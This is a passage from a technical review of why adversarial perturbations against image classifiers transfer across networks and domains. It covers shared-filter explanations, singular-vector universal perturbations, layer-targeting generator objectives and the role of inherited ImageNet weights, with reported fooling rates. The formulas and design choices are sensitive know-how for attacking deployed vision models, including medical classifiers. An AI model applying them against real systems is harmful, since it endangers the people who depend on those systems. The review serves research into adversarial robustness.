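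The theorem relies on the fact that, under a normal distribution, nearly every point lies close to any set that holds at least half the probability. For an image that both classifiers label "cat", the images that both give the same label other than "cat" hold at least half the probability, so one of them is almost always nearby. Moving to it changes both classifiers' answers.

This argument requires two models that can give an image the same label. A pneumonia detector and an ImageNet classifier have no labels in common, so they disagree on every image and δ is 1. The assumption about class sizes then fails, and the formula gives a meaningless share below −100%.

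The geometry can be adapted to unrelated labels at the cost of a longer perturbation. Suppose no class of either classifier covers more than a quarter of the images, which rules out two-class detectors. For an image that f labels i and h labels j, at least half of all images get neither i from f nor j from h, so one of these is nearby too. If f has K labels and h has K′, adding up the chance of failure over every pair of labels gives a share of at least

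$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,K K'\, e^{-t^2/2}$$

for perturbations of length Lt. With 1,000 labels and 10 labels, a length of 5L is enough for 98% of images.

Shared perturbations therefore exist for nearly any two many-class classifiers of the same smoothly generated images, even if their tasks are unrelated. This result is too general to explain transfer. An attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate alone, and neither version of the theorem explains why that perturbation should be one of the shared ones, or why perturbations from some surrogates transfer much better than those from others.

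### Two halves of ImageNet

Naseer and colleagues came closest to separating transfer from shared labels. They split ImageNet into two halves of 500 classes, with no class in both, and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks on the halves from random weights. Neither inherited weights nor shared labels can therefore explain any transfer between the halves.

Both halves are still everyday photographs from one collection, with similar cameras, lighting, backgrounds and textures. ImageNet also has 118 dog classes, so a random split would put closely related breeds in both halves. The non-robust features of one half could therefore easily be useful in the other, as the revised explanation requires.

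Naseer and colleagues designed the test to compare two loss functions. They present the result only as a chart and give no number for random noise. Closing the gap would require training one network from scratch on photographs and another from scratch on a different kind of image, such as X-rays. ChexNet does not meet this condition because its training started from ImageNet weights.

### The perturbation as a feature

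Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, treat a universal perturbation as what the network recognises and the photograph beneath it as noise. They fed the image, the perturbation and their sum to a network separately and recorded all 1,000 class scores each time. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores for the sum and those for each part, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none.

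They first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, the scores for the sum correlated more strongly with the scores for that photograph than with the scores for the other. They then replaced one photograph with a universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 output the label "sea lion". The scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation, while their correlation with the scores for the photograph was close to zero.

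Unlike universal perturbations, perturbations computed for a single image had scores that correlated little with those of the perturbed image. The original photograph's scores were a better match, even though the network mislabeled the perturbed image. The account therefore applies to universal perturbations and may not extend to attacks that adapt to each image.

If photographs are only background noise, it should hardly matter which ones are used to compute the perturbation. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this at a perturbation budget of 10 by replacing ImageNet with other photograph collections. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations computed with ImageNet pushed 59.9% of test images into the chosen class, on average over eight classes. The average was 59.8% with MS-COCO, 58.9% with Pascal VOC and 60.0% with Places365, which consists of scenes.

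The prediction held less well for images less like ordinary photographs. Plain white images and Gaussian noise both gave weaker perturbations, so the background needs some of the structure of real images. The weakness of Nakka and Salzmann's generators trained on X-rays also suggests this, although generators adapt the perturbation to each image.

The account explains why an attacker doesn't need the target's images, but not why a perturbation would work on a different network. Transfer tests by Zhang, Benz and colleagues show that much of the feature is specific to the surrogate. They made a "sea lion" perturbation for VGG-16 and tested it on two other networks that had learned the class from the same photographs. It fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 83.0% of images, but only 13.7% were classified as sea lions. It fooled ResNet-152 on 36.7%, and 0.01% were classified as sea lions.

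The perturbations transferred mostly as a general disturbance, with little of their intended meaning. This is the only kind of transfer possible between domains whose labels do not correspond, and an account based on class features explains little of it.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tests ten ResNet-18 networks trained the same way on CIFAR-10, except for the random seed, to about 95% accuracy. Universal perturbations added to the pixels worked almost as well on the other networks as on the one used to compute them. Perturbations added directly to a network's internal feature maps did far less harm to the other networks. Among these, the ones added at the first layer transferred best.

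The networks had learned nearly the same mapping from pictures to labels, but they represented the pictures differently internally. Shared data can explain why a change to the pixels transfers among the ten networks, since they all take pixels as input and perform the same task. An X-ray classifier and a photograph classifier also take pixels as input, but they perform different tasks. The difference in internal representations does not rule out transfer of attacks on the middle layers. A feature-disruption attack still changes the pixels and uses the surrogate's feature maps only to choose the change. It can transfer if the target has filters that respond to the same pixel patterns, even if those filters are in different positions within the layer.

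## Shared filters in early and middle layers

According to the shared-filter explanation, perturbations transfer across domains because networks trained on different images learn similar filters in all but the late layers, where filters depend on the task. A perturbation that strongly excites or silences the shared filters changes the feature maps of any network that has them. This change spreads through the later layers and shifts the scores enough to change the predicted label. Unlike explanations that rely on shared data, this one does not require the training sets to have images or labels in common.

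### How one pattern disrupts a filter in any picture

The vertical-edge filter in the earlier example has columns of −1, 0 and 1. Suppose a perturbation of vertical stripes raises two columns of pixels by 10, lowers the next two by 10, and repeats this pattern across the picture. At every position, the changes under the filter's left and right columns then differ by 20, so over three rows the filter's output changes by 60 or −60. This is the largest change possible with a budget of 10, because the filter has only six nonzero weights, each 1 or −1. The filter only multiplies and adds, so the change is the same whether the picture shows a dog or a lung.

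A network trained on other pictures will rarely have exactly this filter, but a similar one can also respond to the stripes. If the middle row has −2 and 2, for example, the stripes change the response by 80. They don't change the response of a filter for horizontal edges, because every row of the stripes is the same. Even the original filter's response doesn't change if the stripes are only one column wide. Transfer therefore depends on whether the target network has filters that match the stripes' orientation and width.

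Middle layers respond to more complicated patterns, but the principle is the same. For example, a faint pattern of circles can activate a filter for circular textures across the whole image.

### Evidence that networks share filters

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested how general each layer is. They split ImageNet's classes into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the classes. Copying the first two layers barely reduced accuracy. Copying more layers reduced it further, partly because later layers were more specialized to their original classes and partly because copying only some layers separated them from neighbours they had adapted to. Accuracy fell more when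 one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones.

This experiment shows that one network's first layers can be used for another task, but not that a network trained only on that task would learn the same filters.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected more than 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from hundreds of trained networks in *CNN Filter DB* and compared the distributions of filter shapes across image types, tasks, architectures and layer depths. They concluded that pre-training can succeed on arbitrary datasets that are large and varied enough. But public networks often start from ImageNet weights, so some of the similarity between their filters may come from copying. The shape of a filter also means different things at different depths. For example, a 3×3 grid in the eighth layer combines the feature maps of the seventh, so two networks can have the same grid there while responding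 to different textures.

Nakka and Salzmann compared what the filters respond to, and the patterns that most excite middle filters looked similar across architectures and tasks. Since this is a judgement by eye, they added a numerical measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). It starts by showing the same images to two networks. For each pair of images i and j, one takes the inner product of a layer's responses, after subtracting the average response. This gives a table of values K for one network and L for the other, and in its simplest form the score is

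$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

A score near 1 means that the two layers agree about which images are alike, and 0 means that their tables are unrelated. Nakka and Salzmann computed it for 500 ImageNet photographs, comparing five layers of VGG-16 and five of ResNet-152 with five of DenseNet-121. The highest score that each layer reached with any of the DenseNet-121 layers was:

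| Layer, from input to output | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 (attacked layer) | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.80 (attacked layer) |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

They cite the high scores in the middle layers, typically above 0.75, as another reason for the high transfer. But the scores don't identify the layers that transfer best. In ResNet-152, two earlier layers score slightly higher than the one they attack, and even the last layer reaches 0.74. In VGG-16, the layer after the one they attack scores higher.

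The score also compares whole layers rather than individual filters. For example, if one layer has two filters with responses a and b, and another has two filters with responses (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the inner products between images are identical. The CKA is therefore 1, although no filter in one layer equals a filter in the other. All of these networks were also trained on ImageNet, so the scores measure similarity between architectures, not between domains.

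Zhang and colleagues give one example of a response shared across domains. They averaged the feature maps of an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 over all filters in one layer and did the same for a ResNet-50 classifier trained on cars. For a photograph of a car, the two averaged maps looked alike. They then used the average as a weight in training the generator, so that positions with strong responses counted for more. The weighting lowered the accuracy of bird, car and aircraft classifiers under attack from 46.52% to 36.42%, averaged over four surrogates. On four collections of smaller pictures, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it changed the average accuracy for each surrogate by less than a percentage point. So the shared response helps the attack where the target's pictures resemble ImageNet's. Classifiers for such pictures are also the most likely to have started from ImageNet weights.

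### Universal perturbations as singular vectors

The striped example has a general form. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the single perturbation that changes a chosen layer most across many images. Let f_i(x) be the output of layer i for the image x, and let v be the perturbation. For a small v, the change in the output is approximately linear:

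$$f_i(x+v) - f_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,v, \qquad J_i(x) = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x}$$

The Jacobian matrix J_i(x) lists how much each output of the layer changes when each pixel value changes. The universal perturbation is then the solution of

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{x \in X} \lVert J_i(x)\,v \rVert_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert v \rVert_\infty = \varepsilon$$

where X is a small batch of images. The expression being maximised is the sum of the changes in the layer's outputs, each raised to the power q, so a larger q gives the biggest changes more weight. The constraint fixes the largest change to any pixel value at the budget ε. A solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector, here with p = ∞. It generalises the ordinary singular vector, the direction that a matrix stretches most, which has p = q = 2.

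For VGG-19 and a batch of 64 images, the matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoid writing it out by using only products with it. With J for the matrices of all the images stacked on top of each other, they start from an arbitrary v and repeat the step

$$v \leftarrow \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(J^{\top}\psi(Jv)\big), \qquad \psi(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,|z|^{q-1}$$

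Multiplying by J gives the change that the current pattern causes in the layer. The function ψ emphasises the largest changes, and multiplying by the transpose J^⊤ traces them back to the pixels. Each pixel value then moves by the full budget in the direction that increases those changes. If the classifier's loss on one image takes the place of the layer, J is the gradient and the step becomes the fast gradient sign method.

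Khrulkov and Oseledets computed patterns for several layers, using q = 10, a budget of 10 and the same 64 images each time. They tested the patterns on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The singular value is the size of the change that a pattern with a largest pixel change of 1 causes in the layer.

| Layer | Convolutions passed | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
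|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling | 4 | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Third block, first convolution | 5 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Third block, second convolution | 6 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Third block, third convolution | 7 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

The pattern for the second pooling layer, the closest to the input, did best in both networks. For ResNet-50, the first convolution gave 44%, compared with 34% or 35% for three later layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets conclude that layers near the input seem to give better perturbations. The evidence is thin, since the rate in VGG-19 falls from 60% to 33% one convolution further on and then recovers.

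The table also shows a weakness in the third step of the explanation. In VGG-16, the singular value rises more than fivefold from the top row to the bottom, while the fooling rate barely changes. Layers differ in size and scale, so their singular values are not strictly comparable, but a larger disturbance inside a network evidently does not necessarily change more labels.

The patterns look like fine edges, much like the images that most strongly activate an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that if networks learn to detect edges whatever their architecture, edge-like noise is likely to disrupt predictions in all of them. Their transfer results fit this. The pattern computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 47%, while the best patterns computed on those two networks themselves fooled them on 52% and 44%.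 All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so the results don't show that the pattern would also fool an X-ray network. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) keeps the same formulation but limits how many values the perturbation may change.

### Two objectives for disrupting a layer

Perturbation generators can aim at a layer without the linear approximation, because training compares the layer's actual outputs for the clean picture x and the perturbed picture x′. Nakka and Salzmann maximise the squared distance between the two sets of feature maps:

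$$\max_G\ \lVert f_l(x) - f_l(x') \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum, over every filter and every position in layer l, of the squared change in the response. Zhang and colleagues instead minimise the cosine similarity:

$$\min_G\ \frac{f_l(x) \cdot f_l(x')}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert\ \lVert f_l(x') \rVert}$$

Suppose a layer has two responses, 3 and 4, on the clean picture. A perturbation that doubles them to 6 and 8 gives a squared distance of 25 but leaves the cosine similarity at 1, the same as for no change. A perturbation that turns them into 5 and 0 gives a smaller squared distance, 20, but lowers the cosine similarity to 0.6. The cosine objective is therefore unaffected by a uniform increase in strength and measures only changes in the relative sizes of the responses.

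Both objectives allow the change to be concentrated in a few filters. In the squared distance, one response that changes by 10 contributes as much as a hundred that change by 1. The cosine similarity also falls when the perturbation makes a single response much larger than the rest. If the clean responses together have length 10 and the perturbation adds 30 to one filter that was silent, the similarity drops to 0.32. In the comparison by Jeong and colleagues, the two attacks left specialised classifiers with average accuracies about one point apart, though the attacks also target slightly different layers.

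*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* describes an earlier attack on individual images. The attack starts from an existing adversarial image and modifies it using an intermediate layer of a network. In the paper's opening example, a perturbed photograph of an eft, a young newt, fooled ResNet-18 but not three other networks. The modified version fooled more of the networks.

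### Which layers transfer best

Nakka and Salzmann found that attacks on a network's middle layers almost always transferred best, although attacks on the layers nearest the input should do so if their filters are the most general. They trained generators against each block of layers in five ImageNet networks, with 10,000 training images from ImageNet, comics or paintings, and tested them on ImageNet classifiers and object detectors. The best layer for a given surrogate hardly depended on the target. The one exception was a VGG-16 surrogate with ImageNet images and object detectors as targets, where a somewhat later layer did better.

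They had also tried to disrupt the first layers, whose filters respond to horizontal and vertical stripes, but this took larger perturbations. That may be because a filter in the first layer of VGG-16 takes in only 27 numbers, which limits how much a budget of 10 can change its response. Each output of conv4-1, the layer that Nakka and Salzmann attack, depends on a window of 60 by 60 pixels, or 10,800 numbers, and small changes can add up over all of them.

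Late layers take in even larger windows, but attacking them worked well only on the surrogate. Nakka and Salzmann attribute this to features that are too specific to one architecture and task.

The "low-level" features that Zhang and colleagues disrupt in VGG-16 also come from a middle layer, the third pooling layer, directly before conv4-1. In their appendix, they call the corresponding choice in ResNet-152 a "middle layer".

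In ResNet-152, the two groups do attack different depths. The network has 50 convolutional blocks in four stages of 3, 8, 36 and 3. Zhang and colleagues attack the end of the second stage, after 11 blocks (22% of the total), while Nakka and Salzmann attack the third stage, which ends after 47 (94%). Both count as "middle" if depth is measured in stages rather than blocks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the more informative sweep, because their targets came from other domains. With an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the best layer depended on the target:

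| Targets | Best layer in ResNet-152 | Blocks passed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple pictures (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, SVHN) | End of the first stage | 3 |
| Birds, cars and aircraft | End of the second stage | 11 |
| Other ImageNet networks | Deep layers, such as the end of the fourth stage | 50 |

They conclude that low-level features are more similar across domains and high-level features are more specific to one. The best layer does move towards the input as the target domains become less like ImageNet. This also helps explain why Nakka and Salzmann chose a later layer, since their target models all classified or detected objects in everyday photographs.

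For other ImageNet networks, Zhang and colleagues favour deep layers, whereas Nakka and Salzmann found the final layers worse than the third stage. The two sweeps used different objectives and training sets, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

The other problem is image size. Images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN are 32 by 32 pixels, but a single output of VGG-16's third pooling layer depends on a window 44 pixels wide. A texture that a generator learned at that scale may not fit in such a small image. Earlier layers could therefore do better on these datasets because of resolution rather than more general filters. Comparing the layers on large and small versions of the same images would separate the two explanations.

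In the X-ray surrogate, Nakka and Salzmann attacked the last of the five layers they sampled for their similarity scores. Their sweeps covered the five ImageNet networks but not the X-ray one. The X-ray surrogate's high fooling rates are therefore evidence for disrupting feature maps in general, but not for choosing middle layers, and they are somewhat at odds with the finding that late layers are too specific to transfer.

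### Perturbations that resemble the filters they disrupt

Nakka and Salzmann ranked the filters in the attacked layer by how much the perturbation shifted their responses, then computed the input patterns that excite the top few. The generator's output before clipping repeated these patterns. The most disrupted filters in VGG-16 and SqueezeNet also looked alike, and Nakka and Salzmann attribute the transfer between networks to this resemblance. In one case they also checked the target network. A generator trained against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 99.1% of images, and the most disrupted filters in the two networks responded to similar textures.

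In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi found that Nakka and Salzmann's attack left about 424 of the 512 filters (83%) in the targeted VGG-16 layer largely unaffected. One filter shifted strongly and a handful moderately, and the eight most disrupted all responded to circular textures. The attack's generator drew nearly the same circles on every photograph, as did the generator trained with the cosine objective. Attacks meant to disrupt a whole layer thus mostly draw one texture, and their transfer depends on how much the target model relies on that texture.

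Nakka and Alahi then made the choice of filter deliberate by training a generator to disrupt only filter j:

$$\max_{G_j}\ \lVert f_l^{\,j}(x) - f_l^{\,j}(x') \rVert_2^2$$

They first trained one generator for each of the 512 filters on about 3% of ImageNet, ranked the generators by how well they fooled DenseNet-121, and fully trained the best 40. With a perturbation budget of 10, the top-ranked generator fooled sixteen convolutional ImageNet networks on 84.0% of images on average, compared with 71.5% for the attack on the whole layer. Both attacks used the same surrogate, layer and budget, so the choice of filter accounts for most of the difference. The comparison slightly favours the new method because DenseNet-121, which was used for the ranking, is also one of the sixteen targets. But when the attacker could try all 40 generators, ranking the filters on VGG-16 alone gave almost the same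 result, 95.6% instead of 96.2%.

The best filter depends on the target network. Of the 40 generators, one was the strongest on 23 of 41 ImageNet networks, and various others were strongest on the rest. The whole-layer attack, which produces circles, lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 bird classifier to 23.56%, but that of a SENet-154 bird classifier only to 52.57%. The top single-filter generator lowered them to 36.52% and 37.64%, respectively. Both classifiers had learned the same 200 species, so the unequal effect of the circles comes from the networks, not the domain.

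Perturbations from a generator transfer better than perturbations computed for each image by disrupting the same layers. Nakka and Salzmann used their own objective, on the same layers and at the same budget, to compute a separate perturbation for each image in ten gradient steps. These were as effective as the generator against the surrogate itself (99.4% and 99.7% on ResNet-152, for example), but their average fooling rate on other ImageNet networks was 41.8%, compared with 86.8% for the generator. Disrupting a layer that resembles the target's was therefore not enough for strong transfer. The generator had to find one change that works on many pictures, and such a pattern seems more likely to rely on what a filter responds to in general than on details of one photograph and one network.

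There is some evidence that the disturbance reaches the end of the target network. Nakka and Salzmann used a generator trained on comics against the X-ray classifier to perturb 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They then plotted the final features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The clean and perturbed photographs formed two clearly separate groups, but they did not under the relativistic attack of Naseer and colleagues. t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but the result suggests that the perturbation shifts the features of most photographs in a common direction.

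### What similar filters cannot prove

These experiments show that networks respond to similar patterns and that perturbations transfer between them. Because none of the experiments alters the target's filters, they leave open whether the similarity causes the transfer. Two classifiers can have similar filters because both started from the same weights, and those weights might make both vulnerable in some other way.

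The filter explanation also overlaps with the one based on spatial frequency. Stripes that repeat every four pixels have a frequency of 56 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide. If such stripes fool two networks, the result could mean that the networks share an edge filter or that both are sensitive to that frequency. A test can distinguish the two explanations only if it compares patterns with the same frequencies but different shapes.

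Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on 5,794 bird photographs against a bird classifier built on ResNet-50. Its perturbations lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.78% to 82.62%, whereas those made with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 as the surrogate lowered it to 65.49%. If early and middle filters were much the same in every network, the two surrogates should have done about equally well. The bird generator did much more damage to ImageNet networks, lowering their average accuracy from 74.17% to 44.15%. However, it was trained on far fewer images than the 1.2 million in ImageNet, so its weakness on CIFAR-10 may come from the training images rather than the classifier's filters.

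A direct test could use two networks trained from scratch, one on photographs and the other on X-rays, a pair that the split-ImageNet experiment lacked. For each filter in the surrogate, the test would train a single-filter generator and measure how well any filter in the target detects the same pattern. If shared filters cause transfer, generators aimed at patterns that both networks detect should fool the target more often than the others. Switching off the matching filters in the target should then remove much of the effect, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen filters should not.

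## Weights inherited from ImageNet

Networks for different kinds of picture may have similar filters because their developers started from the same ImageNet weights. Training a network from random weights takes many labelled pictures, and collections of X-rays or bird photographs are often small, so developers commonly fine-tune a public ImageNet classifier instead. The fine-tuned network may retain much of the original. Adversarial perturbations would then transfer across domains partly because the networks share starting weights, and attacks on a network never trained on ImageNet could be much weaker than the published ones.

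### What fine-tuning changes

To turn an ImageNet classifier into a pneumonia detector, a developer removes its last layer, which has 1,000 outputs, attaches a new layer with a single output, and continues training on X-rays. After T steps of plain gradient descent, a weight that started at w₀ has the value

$$w_T = w_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial w}$$

where L_t is the loss at step t and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. Training from scratch follows the same rule from a random w₀. A weight therefore stays near its ImageNet value if its gradients are small or cancel out. A filter for vertical edges may change little, since ribs have edges too, while the layers that combine filters into dog breeds have to change a good deal.

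Ban and Dong, in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), found that fine-tuning changed the weights of later layers more than those of earlier layers in two ResNets and a vision transformer. They measured the change in each layer as the square root of the summed squared differences between its weights before and after fine-tuning, then scaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

Part of this trend may come from the measure, which adds up over all the weights in a layer. If every weight in a ResNet-50 moved by 0.01, the measure would be 0.97 for the first layer, which has 9,408 weights, and 15.4 for a last-stage convolution with 2.36 million. Still, *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) cites earlier work that agrees with the finding, reporting that medical networks remain similar to the ImageNet networks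 they came from.

### The chest X-ray classifier

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin et al., 2017) describes a pneumonia detector initialised with weights from an ImageNet model. Rajpurkar and colleagues replaced the last layer of a DenseNet-121 and trained the whole network on 98,637 X-rays, rescaled with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation. Their optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate started at 0.001. One pass through the X-rays in batches of 16 takes about 6,165 steps, so a weight could in principle move by about 6, much more than the usual size of a filter weight. We therefore can't tell from the procedure how much of the ImageNet network survived, and the paper does not report it.

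A surrogate that starts from ImageNet weights gives the attacker some knowledge of the target's data, which weakens the claim that the X-ray surrogate and its ImageNet targets share nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2019 X-ray attack as one in which the training data and the surrogate both come from the X-ray domain. Nakka and Salzmann define their extreme setting as an attack "without any knowledge of the target model or the target data".

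The same doubt applies to the earlier finding that changing the generator's images harmed transfer more than replacing the ImageNet surrogate with an X-ray one. If Nakka and Salzmann's X-ray network also started from ImageNet weights, they only partly replaced the surrogate, and their experiment understates how much the surrogate's training data matter.

Copied weights cannot explain all of the X-ray transfer, however, because a full set of weights only fits networks of the same architecture. VGG-19 has no layers that correspond to ChexNet's, yet the X-ray attack of Naseer and colleagues fooled it more often than it fooled DenseNet-121, which has matching layers. ChexNet and VGG-19 both learned from ImageNet's photographs, so shared data may explain this transfer. If ChexNet still detects fragile patterns that it learned from photographs, a perturbation that reverses those patterns can also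 fool VGG-19.

### Bird, car and aircraft classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested nine specialised classifiers, one for each combination of subject and backbone. A backbone is the standard network on which a developer builds a classifier, here ResNet-50, SENet-154 or SE-ResNet-101. All nine use a training method called DCL, which Chen, Bai and Zhang designed to make networks learn the details of object parts (*Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition*, 2019). DCL adds a second training stream that breaks up the picture and reconstructs it.

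Zhang and colleagues name the method and the backbones but not the starting weights. They probably started from ImageNet weights, though the evidence doesn't prove it. Fine-tuning is the usual practice for collections of a few thousand photographs, and the classifiers rescale their inputs with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, which a network trained from scratch would not need.

At a perturbation budget of 10 and with ImageNet-trained surrogates, the basic attack of Zhang and colleagues left these average accuracies on the nine specialised classifiers and on four classifiers for small pictures (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN):

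| Surrogate | Birds, cars and aircraft | Small pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 90.85% | 85.42% |
| VGG-16 | 51.07% | 59.94% |
| VGG-19 | 58.71% | 59.93% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.08% | 64.59% |
| DenseNet-169 | 29.23% | 66.73% |

The specialised classifiers lost 44 points on average, and the small-picture classifiers lost 23. Inherited features would explain the gap if the specialised classifiers began as ImageNet networks and the others did not.

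A comparison within one architecture points the same way. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the standard ImageNet version of ResNet-50, so its accuracy can be set beside that of the three specialised classifiers with the same backbone:

| Task of the ResNet-50 target | Clean | VGG-16 surrogate | DenseNet-169 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 74.61% | 25.36% | 6.97% |
| Birds | 87.35% | 32.74% | 21.79% |
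| Cars | 94.35% | 39.61% | 9.58% |
| Aircraft | 92.23% | 28.92% | 8.04% |

With the VGG-16 surrogate, the ImageNet network keeps 34% of its clean accuracy and the specialised networks keep 31% to 42%. With DenseNet-169, the ImageNet network and the aircraft classifier each keep 9%, the car classifier keeps 10% and the bird classifier keeps 25%. The attack works nearly as well on the specialised networks as on the original, as one would expect if they were still largely ImageNet networks.

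Inherited ImageNet weights leave much unexplained even here. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the specialised classifiers average 13% with a ResNet-50 backbone, 34% with SENet-154 and 41% with SE-ResNet-101, although all three backbones learned the same tasks by the same method and probably started from ImageNet weights.

The contrast with small pictures is harder to interpret, because the two groups differ in several other ways:

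- The small pictures have a much lower resolution, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, gives coarser intermediate features.
- The specialised tasks have 100 to 200 classes that look alike, such as related bird species, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the label. Three of the four small collections have only ten classes, and the one with 100 classes lost the most accuracy.
- The specialised classifiers use DCL. The others are ready-made networks from a public code collection.
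- The small-picture classifiers rescale their inputs with a mean and spread of 0.5 instead of ImageNet's values.

Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate other input scalings by randomly shifting and rescaling pictures while the generator trained. This lowered the average accuracy of the small-picture classifiers by a further 2.7 points and that of the specialised ones by 7.2, so differences in scaling probably account for little of the gap. The imitation was approximate, with a typical spread of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also don't state how the small-picture classifiers were initialised, so the difference in initialisation that the comparison is meant to test is an assumption.

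A simple account of inheritance also doesn't easily explain how the surrogates rank. DenseNet-169 is the best surrogate against the specialised classifiers and the worst against those for small pictures. If ancestry only made some targets weaker than others, a surrogate that did well against one group should also do well against the other.

The generator trained against the bird classifier did much more damage to ImageNet networks than to CIFAR-10 networks, and the pattern was similar on the other targets. It lowered accuracy by 25 points on car classifiers and 34 on aircraft classifiers, compared with 10 on the small-image group. A shared origin in ImageNet would produce this pattern, but so would any of the differences listed above.

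### Perturbations computed on the pre-trained network

Inherited weights should matter most when the attacker has the pre-trained network the target started from. Ban and Dong studied this case by computing universal perturbations on a public pre-trained network and adding them to the inputs of classifiers they had fine-tuned from it. Two of the three pre-trained networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, had learned to match altered versions of the same unlabelled image, and the third, a vision transformer, had learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

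Their attack looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the responses of an early layer k, by default the first:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert f_k(x+\delta)\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The average is taken over ImageNet photographs, and the perturbation budget is about 13 on the 0–255 scale. In the strongest version, the attack must also activate the layer on random noise of varying brightness and contrast, so that the perturbation does not depend on ImageNet's statistics. Ban and Dong tested it on ten tasks, including pets, food, textures, cars and house numbers. On average, the targets misclassified 77.8% of the perturbed pictures with ResNet-50, 72.2% with ResNet-101 and 95.3% with the vision transformer. These rates include pictures that the targets would have misclassified without the perturbation.

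The perturbations that best fooled the pre-trained network were not the ones that transferred best to its fine-tuned versions. For ResNet-101, the error rates were:

| Attack | ImageNet | Average of ten fine-tuned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 88% | 44% |
| Enhanced version with momentum | 95% | 59% |
| First-layer attack, without added noise | 37% | 67% |

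The first two attacks target the label scores, which depend on every layer, including the late ones that fine-tuning changes most. The third requires only that the first layer survive fine-tuning. In line with this, Ban and Dong found that the earlier the layer they attacked, the better the perturbation worked after fine-tuning, whereas attacking middle layers worked best on ImageNet itself. Nakka and Salzmann had found the first layers hard to exploit, but their target models had not inherited the surrogate's first layer.

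These results count against an earlier explanation of how errors pass from a pre-trained network to its descendants. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) proposes that each score of a fine-tuned network may be a weighted sum of the pre-trained network's scores. If t(x) holds the old scores and f(x) the new ones, then

$$f_j(x) \approx \sum_k W_{jk}\, t_k(x), \qquad \Delta f_j \approx \sum_k W_{jk}\, \Delta t_k$$

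and a perturbation that changes the old scores will usually change the new ones. It need not: if two old scores change by +3 and −3 and both have a weight of 1, the new score stays the same. The relation is also only approximate. Even if a developer retrains nothing but the last layer of a ResNet-50, the new scores depend on 2,048 features, and the 1,000 old scores do not determine all of them. If the sum held closely, the attacks that did best against the old scores should also have done well against the new ones. In the experiments on ResNet-101, the weakest of the three attacks on ImageNet was the strongest after fine-tuning.

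Ban and Dong attribute their attack's success to what they call gradient alignment. For each photograph, an attack computes the direction in which to change the perturbation, and alignment is the average cosine similarity between the directions for two photographs. It is 0.61 for the first-layer attack, so nearly any photograph yields a similar direction, and 0.002 for the universal perturbation in the table's first row. They report that alignment correlates with success on fine-tuned tasks across eight attacks, but the correlation depends on their own attack. Among the other seven, higher alignment does not go with better transfer. The enhanced universal perturbation has the lowest alignment of all eight but the best result of the seven.

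Longer fine-tuning made the network more vulnerable on STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 55.02% of perturbed pictures correctly after five passes through the training data but only 28.96% after nineteen, while its accuracy on clean pictures rose by 1.63 percentage points. If transfer faded as the weights moved away from their starting values, the later network should have been more robust. Perhaps the first layer barely changed while the later layers came to depend on it more heavily.

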